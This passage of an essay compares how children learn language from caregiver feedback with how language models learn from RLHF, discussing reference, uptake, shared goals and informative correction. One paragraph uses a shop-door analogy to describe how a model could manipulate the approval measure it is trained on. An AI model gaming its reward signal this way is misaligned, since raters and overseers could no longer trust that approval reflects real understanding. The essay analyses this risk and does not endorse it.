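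Opponents reply that Luke can have an intention that a model lacks. Mandelkern and Linzen draw on Saul Kripke's account of names, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that this account requires someone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from. Luke can intend this without knowing anything true about Peano. The paper argues that speakers' intentions are needed to settle which of many possible meanings their words have, and that language models have no such intentions.

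A child who stops calling an animal a "horse" when a parent says "that's a cow" shows that they were trying to use the word as other people do. RLHF can make a model use words as its raters do, but a model could conform in this way without intending to, so its conformity doesn't refute opponents of the comparison.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a different difficulty, which is that a word's history may connect a model's words with people's earlier uses but doesn't fully describe reference. For example, the words on a photocopy of Luke's message are about Peano, but the photocopier hasn't learned a name. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves separate whether a model's words refer from whether the model refers. If the words on a photocopy can refer, that kind of reference can hardly be what children gain from years of feedback.

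The third premise holds only as a claim about reliability. Approval depends on the facts when raters know them, and on understanding when raters have to act on what they understood, but RLHF doesn't guarantee either condition. Beuls and Van Eecke compare the problem to rewarding shop staff for the number of times the door opens. The number is a good measure of how busy the shop is until the staff start opening and closing the door themselves. They think it highly unlikely that any measure of human communication could be completely immune to such manipulation.

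But they don't go as far as the argument's conclusion. They accept that their case against language models would fail if the models learned from human-like sensory experience and their training included a human-like goal of communicating.

### Three hard cases

A caregiver giving feedback usually shares a goal with the child, responds to what they take the child to mean (uptake), and corrects the child by showing what to say instead (informative correction). Because these three normally occur together, only unusual cases can show what each contributes.

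| Case | Shared goal | Real uptake | Informative correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil marked by an unseen examiner | No | Yes | No |
| A child whose caregiver is on autopilot | Usually, but not at the moment | No | Occasionally, out of habit |
| A model rewarded when a listener completes a task | Only as a rule for scoring | Yes, if a program can interpret a message | No |

Suppose a pupil learning French writes a letter about her life every week, and an examiner she never meets marks it out of 20. The examiner reads the letter carefully but doesn't need the news in it. The mark has 21 possible values, so it carries at most 4.4 bits of information, and a mark of 12 doesn't show whether the letter was ungrammatical, unclear or dull.

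She can still learn a lot by experimenting. Suppose she suspects eight phrases, and exactly one of them is lowering her mark. She corrects four and resubmits the letter. If the mark rises, the fault was among those four; otherwise, it is among the other four. Two more resubmissions will identify it if the examiner marks consistently and she knows the right forms.

But if she had only marks, with no textbook and no one's French to imitate, every early letter would score zero and she couldn't tell which were better. Marks can only refine a language she has already partly learned. InstructGPT had pretraining and demonstrations in place of the textbook.

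In the second case, the caregiver is looking at a phone and says "uh-huh" to everything. Because the response never changes, even when the child calls every man "uncle", it carries no information about whether the child was clear. Some learning may continue, since an "uh-huh" at the right moment can encourage a child to keep talking, much as a smile encouraged the babies to babble. The caregiver might even recast "he goed" as "he went, did he?" without paying attention to what the child means. If Saxton is right that the contrast between the two forms is enough, the child could still learn "went".

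The pupil surely learns more about making herself understood than this child does, because her marks depend partly on whether the examiner could follow the letter. She would not learn more if a shared goal were essential. Uptake therefore seems to matter more at any given moment than a shared goal does. But a shared goal makes uptake likely to return, because the caregiver will eventually need information from the child, such as where the child has put the car keys, and will have to listen to the answer.

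An experiment by Stöpler and colleagues, in which a listener answers questions from a model's summary, is a real example of the third case. They first confirmed that the listener did worse when its input was ungrammatical, so the reward contained some information about grammar. Yet none of their training improved the model's grammar. When they penalised long summaries, the model began leaving out small words such as "the" and became worse at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones.

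A listener can answer "Where did they sign the treaty?" from "treaty signed Paris", so rewarding correct answers gives the speaker little incentive to add the missing words. A caregiver might still recast the phrase as "Yes, they signed it in Paris," but the model isn't even shown how the listener interpreted the summary. In the experiment with geometric objects, the speaker pointed to the right object after every failure, which may be one reason the agents learned so well. The tasks differ too much to be sure, since naming a red square is far simpler than writing a summary.

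### What the learner has at stake

The child in the milk example wants the milk. Stöpler and colleagues say children have an "incredible motivation" to acquire language because it lets them request things, entertain people and exchange information, whereas language models "derive no utility from communication". They were writing about models before preference training. They set that training aside because it is usually meant to improve products rather than to model human learning.

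The word "reward" is misleading in RLHF, because the reward does not by itself supply the missing utility. A dog that sits on command gets a biscuit it already wanted, but nothing in RLHF requires the model to want a high score or even to have any information about its score. Training can change the model without such a want, just as a gardener who saves seed from the tallest sunflowers each year will get taller sunflowers, though no sunflower wants to be tall.

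Training might still produce something like a goal in the model, though not necessarily the goal of getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but many people want other things more.

A learner can learn from a response without desiring it. Rats that wandered through a maze without food still learned its layout. Adults who hear a verb in an unexpected pattern become more likely to use that pattern, whether or not they are interested in verbs. The agents that learned to name geometric objects had no interest in them. These examples show that desire isn't necessary for learning, but they don't show what a child gains from having it.

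One benefit of a shared goal is that it gives the child a reason to persist. A thirsty child will keep trying until someone understands, and will practise the sentences it most needs. Engineers can replace this motivation fairly easily by choosing the prompts and making the model answer as often as they like.

Having its own goal also lets the child check the parent's response against something other than the parent's approval, and this benefit is harder to replace. A child who wanted milk and gets juice can tell that the parent misunderstood, even if the parent smiles and says "There you are." In ordinary RLHF, the model has nothing to check the reward against.

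Even this check doesn't strictly require desire. A program that books restaurants could compare the reservation with its instructions, detect that the table is for two instead of four, and try a clearer message. To do this, it needs a standard of success that doesn't depend on the other party's approval. Engineers can provide one when the program can inspect the outcome.

Useful feedback is harder to give without a shared goal when the purpose of speaking is only to be understood. Only the speaker knows what the message was supposed to mean, and only the listener knows how they took it. Two people who both want the message to get across have a reason to share what they know by asking, repeating, pointing and objecting. A rater who marks one answer as better and moves on doesn't have that reason.
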